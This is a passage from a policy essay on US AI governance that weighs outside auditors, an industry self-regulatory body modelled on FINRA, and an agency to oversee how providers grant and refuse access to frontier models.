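The June directive shows the danger of giving a government this power without clear limits. According to Rozenshtein, Amodei had called for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions days before the letter arrived. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* argues that a new regulatory system would achieve little if the executive could still bypass it with export-control letters, so Congress should hold those letters to the same standards.

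An agency also needs capable staff and some stability. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that the director of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, resigned in July after about three months. The administration had replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. Courts have also made enforcement harder. *Governing AI Without Agencies* describes how recent Supreme Court decisions have made it easier for companies to challenge federal agencies' rules and readings of the law, and predicts that industry bodies will therefore take on much of American AI governance.

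### Outside auditors

Auditors could start checking access controls before anyone creates an agency. Much of the work is like ordinary auditing, such as comparing a list of large customers with invoices or testing whether software enforces a cap. They could also check hearings at low cost by reading a random sample. If a provider mishandled 5% of its refusals, an auditor who read 60 of them would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the mishandled cases. Auditors could report how many cases the provider got wrong without publishing customers' data.

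Auditors need rules to audit against, and under the September Accord each company writes its own. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), whose firm sells AI assessments, asks who audits the AI auditors.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare companies that fund their own evaluators to bond issuers, who paid the credit agencies that rated their bonds. That arrangement undermined public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning auditors itself and collecting their fees from the companies, so that an auditor wouldn't lose a client by finding fault.

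Nguyen and colleagues also recommend certifying processes and monitoring continuously, because a test result for one model soon goes out of date. This approach suits access controls, since a procedure for checking customers or hearing appeals can outlast several models.

### An industry body like FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers. The brokers fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026.

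The board of Hassabis's body would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and industry would provide most of the funding. The body would use its own benchmarks to decide which models count as "frontier" and update its tests perhaps every quarter. At first, developers would submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, whether it was open or closed and wherever it came from. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough.

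Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Within days of his essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. The plan, which the administration hadn't published, would give both Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger part in setting safety standards, according to Claims Journal's reprint of the report (*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). It remained unclear what tests the regulator would use, who would fund it and what the SEC would do.

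The best argument for such a body is that it could bind competitors to the same rule and pay enough to hire people who understand the technology. A provider is more willing to refuse a customer if its rivals must do so too. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* adds that members' fees could pay for evaluators without annual appropriations from Congress, and that the government would keep the final say over binding rules. Most large American developers already belong to a voluntary group, the Frontier Model Forum, but an article in Lawfare observes that it has no statutory powers, compulsory membership or government oversight.

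Critics worry that members would control their own regulator. *Adapting financial regulation's institutional model* answers that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal body would at least give the government and outsiders a defined role. This is a fair point about transparency, but the lobbying would probably continue alongside the new body.

FINRA's record is mixed. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former enforcement chief, who said that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply fully. Kahn also reports a finding by SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in investors' disputes, that FINRA labelled no brokers "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to apply that label to high-risk brokers, although at least 13 seemed to qualify.

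The history of FINRA's board suggests that safeguards against industry control need constant defence. In 1996 the SEC found that brokers had undue influence over FINRA's predecessor, and the settlement required substantial public representation in its governance. In November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let industry members outnumber public members by one or two, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The smallest board could then have seven industry members, five public members and the chief executive. FINRA argues that the main conflict ended when its predecessor sold the Nasdaq stock market in 2006. It would keep a public majority on its audit committee.

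Hassabis's plan also leaves out most of what the four duties require. It would test what a model can do before release, but it contains no rules on which customers a developer must report, refuse or serve. An industry body might do well at updating the list of models that a duty covers, or at matching customers across providers, but it would be a poor judge of whether a member had wrongly refused a competitor.

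A government could have the legislature set the duties, an agency enforce them, auditors check the records and an industry body maintain the technical definitions. Nguyen and colleagues propose a similar separation, in which no AI company's money pays for writing the safety standards, and companies promise funding and access to their models together, for several years at a time. In *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*, Covino prefers the electricity grid's system of self-regulation as a model, but also wants a technically competent public agency to oversee it.

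According to the Cato Institute, Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975 after experience had exposed gaps in the securities industry's self-regulation. The change made more of the industry's rules and disciplinary decisions subject to federal approval or review. An agency overseeing AI access would need those powers from the start for decisions to refuse people, because a customer wrongly cut off today can't wait for Congress to discover that the industry's appeals don't work.
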